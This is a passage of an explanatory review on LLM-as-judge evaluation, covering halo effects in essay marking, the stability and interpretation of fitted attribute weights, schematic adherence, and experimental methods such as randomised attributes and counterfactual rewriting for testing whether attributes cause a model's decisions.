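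If the equation predicts 120 for both grammar and argument and the judge gives 160 for both, both residuals are positive. If the two residuals rise and fall together from essay to essay, something specific to this judge's view of each essay is affecting both marks. Sunkavalli measures halo as the average correlation between residuals over all ten pairs of competencies.

On the Portuguese essays, the mean residual correlation was 0.264, and individual models ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The raw correlations between the marks were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.79, because they include real differences between good and bad essays. Even the residual correlation can overstate the error, because the equation gives each essay a single quality. A judge who correctly notices a merit that the others missed may also have positive residuals on several competencies.

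Whether models show more halo than people depends heavily on the comparison. Sunkavalli first compared the models with trained human raters on two sets of the English essays. Residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 for the raters of one set and 0.26 for those of the other. The models' halo exceeded the pooled human figure of 0.148 by slightly more than the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the models had marked different essays, in a different language and with a different rubric.

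Sunkavalli then had 11 models mark the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and calculated everyone's residuals together. The result reversed:

| English essay set | 11 models | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set, so there is no credible evidence that the models have more halo than trained people. The check doesn't establish that they have less, either. Sunkavalli added the check after seeing the first result and considers the question open until someone repeats the comparison with a plan fixed in advance.

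The human figures show why caution is necessary, because the human raters' halo rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 when the models were added to the analysis, even though the raters and their marks were the same. A likely reason is that, with 11 models in the pool, the estimated quality of an essay mostly reflects the models' scores. A human rater who disagrees with those scores then has residuals in the same direction on every trait, which counts as halo.

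Halo makes it harder to explain decisions with attribute scores. If the charity's scores for experience, writing and fit rise and fall together, a regression gives little information about which of them matters. In a linear regression with two attributes that correlate at $r$, the correlation multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by $1/(1-r^2)$. This factor is about 2.7 at a correlation of 0.79, the top of the range for raw correlations in the audit.

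### One attribute at a time

Asking about each attribute separately reduces halo. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models re-mark 125 Portuguese essays with one call for each competency. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. Some halo remained, probably because each call still contained the whole essay. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) also reports that judges give similar scores across dimensions even when some are weaker, and that scoring each dimension independently can reduce this.

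Scores with less halo aren't necessarily more accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three models on nine sets of human-labeled texts, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call.

| Model | Verdicts that differed between the two methods | Verdicts that changed when the whole-rubric call was repeated |
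|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% |

The repeats covered only a tenth of the texts, but on those texts, too, switching methods changed more verdicts than rerunning the same method did. Neither method was clearly more accurate, and only four of 27 comparisons showed a significant difference. Scoring the whole rubric in one call was about six points more accurate for two models on essays by English learners, while separate calls were about five points more accurate in the other two cases. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini, so cost is a modest objection to them.

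### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if the same procedure keeps producing it, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Repetition can improve only reliability. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated each response ten times at temperature 0.7, and at least a fifth of the ratings differed from the most common one. Averaging is a sensible way to reduce this kind of noise.

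In the essay audit, noise was a small problem. Sunkavalli used a measure of self-consistency that runs from 0 to 1:

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rep}}/k}$$

The numerator is the variance between essays, $\sigma^2_{\text{rep}}$ is the variance between repeated marks for the same essay, and $k$ is the number of repeats. Nine models reached 0.80 with one marking per essay, and the other three needed two. The temperature setting accounted for 38 to 100 per cent of the variance between repeats.

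The larger errors were stable differences in how leniently the models marked. On the total scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model marked 30 points above the human reference on average and the most severe 189 points below. All 12 models still had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant difference does not affect a correlation. All five version changes in the audit also shifted the marks by more than chance would explain, and the change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered them by 133 points.

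A rough calculation shows how little averaging can do about this. The expected squared error of an average of $k$ marks is

$$\text{error}^2 = \text{offset}^2 + \text{other stable disagreement}^2 + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rep}}}{k}$$

For Sonnet 4.6, the typical error after three markings was 243 points. The noise variance for a single marking, averaged across the models, was 1,877. Three markings reduce it to 626, which is about 1 per cent of the squared error (243²). Endless repetition would therefore lower the error only to about 242 points, while subtracting the model's average offset of 189 points would lower it to about 153.

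The correction requires a sample of essays that people have marked, and it is right for grading but wrong for explaining a decision. If the charity's model underrates Lee's writing and ranks Lee on that basis, correcting the writing score to match human opinion would hide the reason for the ranking. A constant offset also does no harm in a comparison, since it cancels when one applicant's score is subtracted from the other's. Averaging the ratings of two or three different models, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff advise, is also wrong for explaining a decision. Averaging brought the ratings closer to human opinion by about a third, but the average doesn't describe any of the models that made the decision.

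The changes that Kim and colleagues found are a problem for either purpose. If the score for Lee's writing depends on whether 1 or 5 means excellent, at least one of the two scores does not match the assessment behind the ranking, and agreement with human raters cannot show which.

### Choosing a procedure

For the charity, the evidence supports taking the scores from the same model version that produced the ranking, with a separate call for each attribute. The scale should have no negative values and should include a description of each value. A few cases should also be scored on the reversed scale as a check. Using several wordings is more informative than repeating one many times, because repeats cannot reveal an error that comes from the wording. In Sunkavalli's audit, rewording the Portuguese rubric left the models in nearly the same order of severity (a rank correlation of 0.89), but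 rewording the English rubric changed the order more (0.56).

The choice between asking for absolute scores and asking for comparisons, such as "Who writes better, Dana or Lee?", is less clear. A comparison removes the effect of how harshly the model scores in general, but it introduces the order effects that Roy and colleagues found with pairs of résumés. Asking in both orders, as *JudgeProfile* does, reveals such effects. A comparison also doesn't show how large the difference is, unless the question asks for that too. Vaugrante and Hagendorff note that most earlier research on judges' biases dealt with comparisons, which leaves absolute ratings less well understood. Kim and colleagues have not tested scale reversal on responses that a judge sees side by side.

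Choosing when to ask for the scores involves a similar trade-off. A model asked for scores after its verdict in the same conversation may fit them to that verdict, but scores given first may influence the verdict. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested how an earlier number affects a later one. It asked 20 models to choose a budget share, and in one version first asked whether they intended to allocate more than, say, 87 per cent. The average pull towards such numbers was 0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no effect. The models date from 2024 and the task was not attribute scoring, so the size of the effect may differ for the charity.

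A fresh conversation for the scores avoids influence in both directions, but the model then has to assess Lee's writing anew.

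## If attribute scores predict a decision, are they the reasons for it?

An equation can predict a model's decisions well even when none of the scores in it played any part in producing them. Suppose the charity collects attribute scores in separate calls and fits an equation to them, and the equation correctly predicts the model's preferred applicant in eight of ten new pairs. Even if writing has the largest weight, the manager can't conclude from this that the model ranked Dana second because of the writing.

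*JudgeProfile*, from September 2026, fitted equations of this kind using 21 judges with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. The judges compared 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public data sets. Each judge chose the better response overall and, in separate calls, the response with more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, humour, factual accuracy and harmfulness. The researchers asked every attribute question twice, with the responses in opposite orders, which took 182.7 million calls. They counted an answer only if the judge chose the same response both times.

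### Perception and prioritization

The study divides a judgement into perception, which is how a judge compares the responses on each attribute, and prioritization, which is how much each attribute counts towards the verdict. For judge $j$, the behavioural model is the charity's logistic regression with 87 attributes instead of three:

$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = b_j + \sum_{k=1}^{87} w_{jk}\,d_{jk}$$

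Here $p_j$ is the probability that the judge prefers response A, $b_j$ is an intercept, and each $w_{jk}$ is a revealed weight. The comparison $d_{jk}$ is 1 if the judge found more of attribute $k$ in response A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no consistent answer.

*JudgeProfile* first tested whether judges that choose different winners also rate the responses' attributes differently. This analysis excluded the two smallest models, which chose whichever response came second about 80 per cent of the time. The other 19 agreed on 91.9 per cent of attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and on 85.9 per cent when they chose different winners. In one case, the 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, but all of them found plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found plan A more insightful. *JudgeProfile* calls this pattern a hidden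 consensus. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 21 selected cases, with 57.6 per cent agreement on the winner and 92.8 per cent on the attributes.

These figures overstate the consensus. The 85.9 per cent covers only comparisons on which both judges answered consistently. On pairs where the judges chose different winners, 22 per cent of comparisons met that condition. With a single reading of each attribute, agreement falls to 69.5 per cent. On a matched set of responses, the judges agreed no more often on single readings of the attributes than on their verdicts (76.5 against 76.7 per cent).

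Agreement is also lower on some of the attributes that best predict the verdict. Across all 21 judges, those who picked different winners agreed 92.5 per cent of the time about which response was more verbose, but only 66.0 per cent about which had the more correct final answer and 64.2 per cent about which was more factually accurate. Judges may therefore often disagree about the winner because they disagree about the facts.

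Different priorities also seem to matter. When two judges each gave consistent answers on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners in 14.5 per cent of cases. This figure fell to 7.5 per cent when the minimum was raised to 40 shared attributes, so part of the disagreement probably came from attributes on which one judge had given no consistent answer.

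The fitted weights are also stable. The researchers divided the data in half, fitted each judge's weights on both halves and correlated the two sets. After a standard correction for the smaller samples, the correlations were between 0.911 and 0.986. The weights of different judges correlated at only 0.609 on average. Sampling error can't explain this lower figure, because simulated judges with identical true weights had fitted weights that correlated at 0.944.

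These weights are not necessarily values that each judge has and applies. *JudgeProfile* says that they "describe the judge's behavior, not its internal computation". One of the study's controls shows why this distinction matters.

### Other judges' scores predict almost as well

If a judge's attribute answers reveal how that judge reached its verdict, they should predict the verdict better than other judges' answers do. In a related test, the researchers replaced each judge's answers with the majority answers of all 19 judges and refitted the weights to each judge's own verdicts. Average accuracy on verdicts not used in the fit was 0.820 with the majority answers and 0.822 with the judge's own.

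On average, then, it hardly helps to know how a particular judge scored the attributes. The scores may mainly describe the texts. Someone could predict a film critic's favourites from other people's notes on each film's length, pace and humour, because the notes describe the films the critic is responding to. This would work even if the critic had never read the notes, and the notes would not record what the critic was thinking.

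Despite the near tie, a judge's own answers may still contain information specific to that judge. The majority answer of 19 judges is less noisy than one judge's answer and leaves fewer comparisons unanswered, which may have offset the loss of individual information. The results also varied by judge. A judge's own answers predicted better for 13 of the 19, by as much as 3.5 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B, while the majority answers were 2.7 points better for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Still, the control shows that an equation can predict a judge's verdicts about as well when the judge's only contribution to the attribute answers is its one vote in the majority.

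In another test, the researchers kept each judge's own attribute answers but replaced its weights with those fitted to Qwen3.5-27B. Accuracy on the data used for fitting fell only from 0.822 to 0.799, so two judges can have quite different weights while the equations predict mostly the same verdicts. This is likely to happen when many attributes overlap, as depth, explanatory depth, detail level, elaboration and informativeness do. A large weight on "depth" in one judge and on "detail level" in another may describe nearly the same behaviour.

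### A verdict that no attribute score affects

A small invented example shows how far prediction and causation can come apart. Suppose a judge reads a response and forms an overall impression, $G$, which completely fixes its verdict. When someone later asks about clarity, rigour or any other attribute, the judge's score is the same impression plus some noise:

$$S_i = 0.8\,G + e_i$$

The impression and each score have a variance of 1, so the noise $e_i$ has a variance of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. The noise is independent across scores. Any two scores correlate at 0.64 because they share $G$.

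No score affects the verdict, which depends on $G$ alone. Yet a linear regression of the verdict on $k$ scores explains this share of its variance:

$$R^2 = \frac{0.64\,k}{1 + 0.64\,(k-1)}$$

| Scores in the regression | Variance explained | Weight on each score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.22 |
| 87 | 99% | 0.01 |

Each extra score is another noisy measurement of $G$, and combining the measurements cancels some of the noise. With 87 scores, the regression would reproduce the verdict almost perfectly. A more complete list of attributes improves the prediction but does not help explain what caused the verdict. Drawing the same correlations as a network of arrows, as Jenny and colleagues did for the debates, would not help explain the cause either.

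The example can also produce what looks like a distinctive set of priorities. Let the clarity score be $0.9\,G$ plus noise and the humour score $0.5\,G$ plus noise, with each score again having a variance of 1. The regression gives clarity a weight of 0.85 and humour a weight of 0.12. Clarity's weight is about seven times as large only because the clarity scores follow the impression more closely. These weights would be nearly the same in both halves of a large data set. A second judge whose humour scores followed its impression more closely would have different but equally reproducible weights. Weights can therefore be highly reliable within judges and weakly correlated between them even if the attribute scores affect nothing.

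The judges in *JudgeProfile* do not fit the example in its pure form, because they mostly agreed about the attributes even when their verdicts were opposite. If their attribute answers had followed only a private impression, they would usually have disagreed. The answers must depend a good deal on the text, but it is harder to exclude a mixture of text and impression. When two judges chose the same winner, they agreed on which final answer was more correct 91.9 per cent of the time, against 66.0 per cent when they chose different winners. For verbosity the figures were 93.5 and 92.5 per cent. Judges may pick the response they consider correct, which would make perceived correctness a reason for the verdict. Or they may call their favourite response more correct, which would be a halo effect like the one Sunkavalli measured in essay marks. The fitted weight on correctness would be positive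 in both cases.

Some evidence from inside the models suggests that a common judgement signal exists. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes the part of the network's processing that forms a judgement from a final stage that puts it into the requested format, and supports this distinction by steering internal activity and transferring it between formats. This makes something like $G$ more plausible, but a signal shared by several answer formats may not be shared by questions about clarity, rigour and humour.

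If clearer writing improves the overall impression $G$, then clarity does affect the verdict, through $G$. But $G$ could equally come from length alone, and the regression would give the same weights as long as the scores had the same relation to $G$. The table above therefore doesn't show which properties of the text produced the impression.

### How much of a verdict do the criteria explain?

Many organisations give a judge a list of criteria and would like to know whether its verdicts follow them. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find out in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark on which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of a fixed baseline model. The judge had to state a preference on each of five criteria as well as an overall preference. The researchers then compared the ranked models' scores, averaging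 the results over four judges.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score, across ranked models |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

They concluded that judges implicitly reweight the criteria in favour of style. The near-perfect correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because each model's score is an average over many questions and averaging removes noise. In the invented example, a single attribute score correlates with the verdict at 0.8. If a tenth of the variation in impressions comes from differences between models, averaging over 500 questions raises the correlation across models to about 0.99, even though no attribute score affects any verdict.

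The same study also altered the best-scoring model's responses and had a judge compare them again. Compressing the responses cut the model's score by 63 per cent, although conciseness had hardly correlated with the overall score. Changing one important fact in each response cut the score by only 13 per cent, although correctness had a correlation of 0.881 with the overall score. The correlations were therefore a poor guide to how changing the responses would affect the score. The losses can't be used to rank the criteria, because the edits differed in size and compression may also have removed useful content.

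Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked at individual verdicts instead of averages. They introduced schematic adherence, the share of the variance in a judge's overall verdicts that its criterion scores explain. They fit the equation

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $o_i$ is the overall verdict on comparison $i$ as a number and $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$. With $\hat o_i$ as the predicted verdict and $\bar o$ as the average one, the share explained is

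$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat o_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar o)^2}$$

They repeat the calculation with squares and products of the criterion scores added to the equation, and report the higher value.

| Judge | Schematic adherence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
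| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10–0.13 |

The simple linear equation already gave 0.998 for the benchmark's overall rankings. The criteria can therefore explain a judge's ranking of models almost perfectly while leaving its individual verdicts largely unexplained.

A low value may mean that the judge departs from its own rubric, which is the study's interpretation. But a judge can also get a low value by following the prompt's instruction to consider, for each task, how much each criterion should count. For example, a judge might decide half of the questions purely on correctness and the other half purely on style. If the two scores are independent and vary equally, an equation with one fixed set of weights explains only 50 per cent of the variance, even though the criterion scores determine every verdict. Adding squares and products of the scores doesn't help, because nothing in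 the equation identifies the type of question.

This defence works only when the criteria differ enough. If the correctness and style scores correlate at $r$, the share explained in this example is $(1+r)/2$. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues report correlations above 0.93 for most criteria. At $r = 0.93$ the share would be 0.965, so if a judge's scores were correlated that strongly, changing priorities could hardly account for an explained share of 0.10.

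Random variation in the answers would also lower the value, and unusable answers might too if the analysis treats them as ties. The reported deviation rates for DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores range from 8 to 40 per cent depending on the setting, compared with 0.06 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. A low value does show that no single equation of this form can recover the judge's verdicts from its criterion scores. An auditor who has only the scores would often predict the wrong verdict.

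A high schematic adherence value does not establish that a judge based its verdict on its criterion scores. Here, unlike in *JudgeProfile*, the judge wrote the scores before the verdict in the same answer, so they were in the context and could have influenced the verdict. But the model may already have been favouring one response when it wrote them. The judge from the invented example, whose five scores only reflect its impression, would reach 0.90, a higher value than any real judge's. The judge that weighs independent criteria differently from question to question, as instructed, would get 0.50. Choosing the judge with the higher schematic adherence would therefore not select the one that best follows its criteria.

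That mistake could carry over into methods that use the measure. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) uses $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ as one measure of a judge's bias, and adds random noise to the judge's scores to limit the effect of such biases. By this measure, the judge that echoes its impression has a bias of 0.32 and the obedient judge has 0.71. The unexplained part of a verdict may contain a sensible response to the particular case as well as bias.

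### What predictive weights are good for

The weights can still be useful, because an organisation choosing between two judges may care mainly about which responses each one tends to prefer, and stable weights summarise that well. The comparison is clearest when the researcher fits both judges' verdicts to the same attribute answers, so that differences in scoring can't be mistaken for differences in priorities. *JudgeProfile* makes a comparison of this kind and reports that Gemma-4-31B had a larger weight on following instructions than on correctness, while Gemma-3-27B had a larger weight on empathy than on correctness. That would matter to someone choosing a judge for medical advice, whatever mechanism produced it.

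The weights can also help to adjust a judge. *JudgeProfile* kept each judge and its attribute answers the same but fitted new weights to each data set's reference labels, which come from people, another model or a benchmark and mark one response as better. On pairs held back for testing, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48 to 71.97 per cent, and all 21 judges improved. The adjusted system decides by applying the new weights to the answers, so these weights produce its decisions, although they didn't produce the original judge's.

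With 256 labels per data set, this reweighting beat training the model itself further on all four judges. With all the available labels, further training was better on three of the four. That fits the idea that a language model can learn distinctions a fixed sum of attributes misses.

The largest gain was on the RM-Bench benchmark, where agreement rose from 65.05 to 94.44 per cent. The researchers had used only pairs in which the response marked as better was plain and the other was longer and more heavily formatted. New weights could therefore match the labels by penalising length and formatting, even if the plain response had been marked as better for other reasons. The same weights would probably do badly on pairs where the better response was more elaborate. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 percentage points.

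Even agreement with good labels is limited evidence that a judge responds to the right quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that methods that took no account of the quality being judged reproduced between 55 and 67 per cent of the labels in five public data sets. An auditor would want to compare a reweighted judge with such a baseline as well as with the original judge.

Reweighting can also discard useful information. On JudgeBench, a benchmark that includes comparisons based on correctness, the new weights lowered Kimi-K3's agreement with the labels from 93.5 to 80.5 per cent. Kimi-K3's own verdicts may have reflected something that the 87 attributes don't capture, such as a specific calculation error. The 463 training pairs may also have been too few to fit so many weights.

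Telling a judge which attributes to consider is a less direct way to adjust it. For each of four judges and each data set, the researchers put the six attributes with the largest target weights into the prompt as criteria. Agreement with the labels rose for all four judges. But for Qwen3.5-4B, the similarity between the weights fitted to its verdicts and the target weights fell from 58.9 to 54.2 per cent. Its verdicts were closer to the desired ones, but the weights fitted to them were not closer to those the equation associated with the desired verdicts.

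## Which experiments can show that an attribute caused a decision?

The causal effect of an attribute is the change in a decision when someone sets that attribute to another value and leaves everything else as it was. Suppose the charity's model ranks Lee first with probability 0.8, and someone then roughens the writing in Lee's letter without touching its content. If the probability falls to 0.5, the writing had an effect of 0.3 on that ranking. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, write the average effect over many texts as

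$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(C=c')] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(C=c)]$$

Here $f(X)$ is the model's output for a text $X$, and $C$ is the attribute. The notation $do(C=c')$ means that the experimenter sets the attribute to $c'$ instead of looking for texts that already have that value. If the attribute helps some applicants and harms others, the average can be zero even when individual effects are large.

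Comparing cases that happen to differ doesn't measure this effect. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, explain why for reward models, which score chatbot responses so that developers can train other models on the scores. Suppose a reward model deducts one point for typos and ignores sentiment. If 60 per cent of the negative reviews in a data set contain typos and only 10 per cent of the positive ones do, the positive reviews will score half a point higher on average. Someone who compared the averages would wrongly conclude that positive sentiment raises the score, and a larger data set would only make them more confident.

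### Options with random attributes

An experimenter can break the links between attributes by drawing them at random. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had 12 models recommend one hotel from sets of five invented hotels, with 3,024 sets per model. Each hotel's attributes and place in the list were random. Hotels with and without an eco-certificate therefore had the same ratings and prices on average, so any difference in how often the models chose them was an effect of the certificate.

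| Change to a hotel | Effect on the probability of recommendation |
|---|---|
| Top guest rating instead of the lowest | +31.6 percentage points |
| Highest price instead of the lowest | −30.0 |
| Eco-certificate | +11.6 |
| Part of a chain | −1.8 |
| Management responds to reviews | +0.1 |

Being first on the list also mattered, about as much as a price cut of $12 a night, although the models differed widely.

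The regression behind these numbers resembles the behavioural model in *JudgeProfile*, but its inputs are values the researchers set rather than ratings the language model produced. The language model's overall impression of a hotel can't have influenced the hotel's price, so the objection about a hidden common impression doesn't apply.

The same design can put a price on an attribute without asking the model what matters to it. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, combined room attributes into 480 hotel rooms and paired them at random into 240 choices. The models answered only "A" or "B". From a logit model of the choices, with weight $b_k$ on attribute $k$, the willingness to pay is

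$$\text{WTP}_k = -\frac{b_k}{b_{\text{price}}}$$

This is the price increase that would cancel the attribute's appeal. The table gives some of the results in Hong Kong dollars per night, next to an earlier study's estimates for people.

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
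| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |

Randomisation shows that a line of text caused choices, but it can't separate the effect of the amenity from the effect of how the line describes it. The club seems to influence the models' choices far more than people's, but the prompt described it at unusual length, mentioning its breakfast and evening cocktails. When the researchers cut that description, the club's value fell by about half for all three models. When they added famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbour view, the view's value nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two.

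The formula also fails when a model doesn't trade price against comfort. When Gemini was told that the user's company was paying for everything, its estimated willingness to pay for club access was HK$92,562, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. Price probably had so little influence on its choices that the formula divided by a number close to zero. When Gemini was told that the user was a student on a tight budget, it always chose the cheaper room, so its choices gave no information about how it weighed the other attributes. Some smaller models tended to choose the first option.

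Even a sound average can hide interactions, where the effect of one attribute depends on another attribute or on the user. Baig and colleagues found that the small penalty for chain hotels was largest when the user cared about sustainability and disappeared for a business traveller. Interactions are also harder to detect: their experiment could reliably detect a guest-rating effect of 2.3 percentage points, but an interaction between rating and number of reviews had to reach 5.4 points. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) compared models with human participants in experiments of this kind and found that the models came fairly close to people in how often they chose each attribute level, but didn't consistently reproduce the combinations that people chose.

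### Small edits to a text

The attributes in a real application often depend on one another, so an experimenter who wants to study one attribute usually has to edit the application. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, wrote 70 decision questions with blanks for a person's age, race and gender, and filled the blanks in every combination to make 9,450 prompts. Without any further instructions, Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-white people in some settings and disadvantaged people over 60. Because everything else in a question stayed the same, the demographic details must have caused the differences.

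The size of the effect depended on how the text conveyed the attribute. When the text implied race and gender through a name instead of stating them, the advantage for non-white people was much smaller, and for Black people it was no longer statistically significant. A name is a weaker signal of race than the word "Black", and it may also suggest an age or a social class. Arcuschin and colleagues signalled gender by changing pronouns, by changing first names ("Neil" to "Neila") or by adding phrases such as "male Director". Across the versions they counted as unmentioned biases in Claude Sonnet 4's hiring decisions, the advantage for women ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points. Some of that spread may be chance, but an auditor should still report the effect of a particular edit, not of gender in general.

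Edits can also change more than the experimenter intended. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to reject attributes whose edits introduced other differences, but some unlikely combinations remained, such as a loan applicant called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. The model being tested might respond to the unusual combination as well as to the religion.

Some attributes can't change without others changing too. If the charity cuts Dana's experience from nine years to two, it must also change the dates of her jobs, and perhaps her seniority and apparent age, or the file will be inconsistent. Toker and colleagues handle this by specifying in advance which attributes influence which others. They calculate each attribute from its causes plus some random noise, and a language model writes a text from the resulting values. To intervene, they set one attribute, keep the noise fixed,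 recalculate everything that depends on that attribute, and have the model write a new text.

This method measures an attribute's total effect, including any effect through mediators such as seniority. An edit that holds Dana's seniority fixed excludes the effect through seniority. Either can be the right quantity, so an auditor has to decide which one answers the charity's question. The method's main weakness is that it relies on synthetic texts and on causal links that the researchers assumed.

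### Removing an attribute or making the options equal

An experimenter can delete an attribute instead of changing it. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compared deletion with replacement on a question about two volunteers at a bake sale, a low-income man asking for help with measurements and a rich man checking the oven. Asked which man was generally incompetent, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always answered that this was undetermined.

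When the researchers deleted the information about both men's wealth, the two GPT models often chose the man who asked for help. Mentioning wealth had therefore helped to stop them from choosing, probably because of safety training. The researchers measured the effect of which man was rich by swapping the two descriptions. When the rich man was the one asking for help, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose him.

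A deletion that leaves the decision unchanged is weaker evidence than one that changes it, because the rest of the text may still imply the attribute. If someone deletes "nine years of experience" from Dana's file, the model can still work out the total from the dates of her jobs. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when attributes are correlated, and suggest changing several at once.

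Making the options equal on an attribute avoids gaps in the text. The charity could give Dana and Lee the same experience and see whether the ranking changes. This tests whether the difference in experience was necessary for the result, but it can miss a cause when another is enough to produce the same result. Suppose Dana's experience is worth 2 points to the model, and Lee's better writing and better fit are worth 3 points each, so Lee wins by 4. Lee still wins by 1 if writing alone or fit alone is made equal. If the charity looks only at who comes first, neither attribute seems to matter, although Dana would win by 2 if both were equal. The charity would learn more by measuring how the probability of each ranking changes than by counting reversals.

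Crude deletion also produces text unlike what the model normally sees. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) used several ways of replacing words to rank methods that measure each word's importance. For an off-the-shelf model, the rankings agreed well only when an editing model had written natural replacements. Erasing words or inserting placeholders gave different rankings, probably because the model was responding to the unnatural text. The same problem could affect occlusion, the removal of an attribute from the input, which Freedman and Toni use alongside reported weights.

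### Rewriting a text to change its clarity or helpfulness

An attribute such as clarity usually depends on more than one word, so experimenters ask a language model to rewrite the text. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) did this for 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness and harmlessness, in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o identified the words relevant to an attribute, then used them to guide a rewrite that made the preferred response worse on that attribute or the rejected one better. Each rewrite showed whether that change was enough to reverse the reward model's preference.

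The share of flips for each attribute gives a rough profile of a reward model. On a data set about harmful requests, making the preferred response more harmful often reversed the preference of the only model trained on that data. It did so less often for the other two models. The model trained on that data also had an unexpected weakness. In a conversation about betting on dog fights, it gave a good response a higher reward after the rewrite added disrespectful language.

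These flip rates can't be used to rank the attributes as causes, because one rewrite may change its attribute much more than another does, and a preference flips more easily when the two original rewards were close. A rewrite aimed at helpfulness may also change length, tone and correctness. In the data set with the longest responses, the method found reversals in both directions for only a third of the pairs.

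Reber and colleagues developed a correction for some of these side effects. They took film reviews, added typos only to those that began with a vowel, and estimated how much beginning with a vowel affects a reward model. The true effect should be close to zero. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and got a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and corrected the typos without being asked, which raised the reward to −5.6. Comparing the two reviews would suggest that the initial vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

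Rewriting the text a second time, back to the original value of the attribute, corrects for this. The new version began with "It was great", still had no typos, and also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero because both contain the same side effect. As the researchers added more typos, estimates from a single rewrite became more biased, while those from double rewriting stayed near zero.

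Double rewriting assumes that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their influence on the reward simply adds to that of the attribute. Correcting typos probably meets the first condition. Changes in length often don't, because a model tends to add text when making a response more helpful and to cut text when making it less helpful. The estimate then includes the effect of length. Still, across several leading reward models, simple comparisons gave much larger effects for length than double rewriting did, so some of the supposed bias towards long answers may come from how people measured it.

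Attribute scores can help to check a rewrite. The charity could have the model score both versions of Lee's letter on writing, experience and fit. If the writing score doesn't change, the rewrite may have failed. If the experience score also changes, either the rewrite changed the facts or the better writing affected the experience score through a halo effect. Someone has to read both letters to find out which.

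### Comparing an explanation with causal effects

Once an experimenter has measured what influenced a decision, they can check whether the model's explanation agrees. Matton and colleagues compare two numbers for each concept in a question, such as the wealth of the volunteers. The causal effect is the average change in the model's answers across edits to the concept:

$$CE(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c'\in\mathbb{C}'} D_{KL}\big(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

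Here $\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of alternative values, $x_{c\to c'}$ is the edited question, and $P(Y)$ is the distribution of the model's answers. The divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The other number, the explanation-implied effect, is the share of explanations in which the model cites the concept as a reason, averaged over the original and edited questions. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question.

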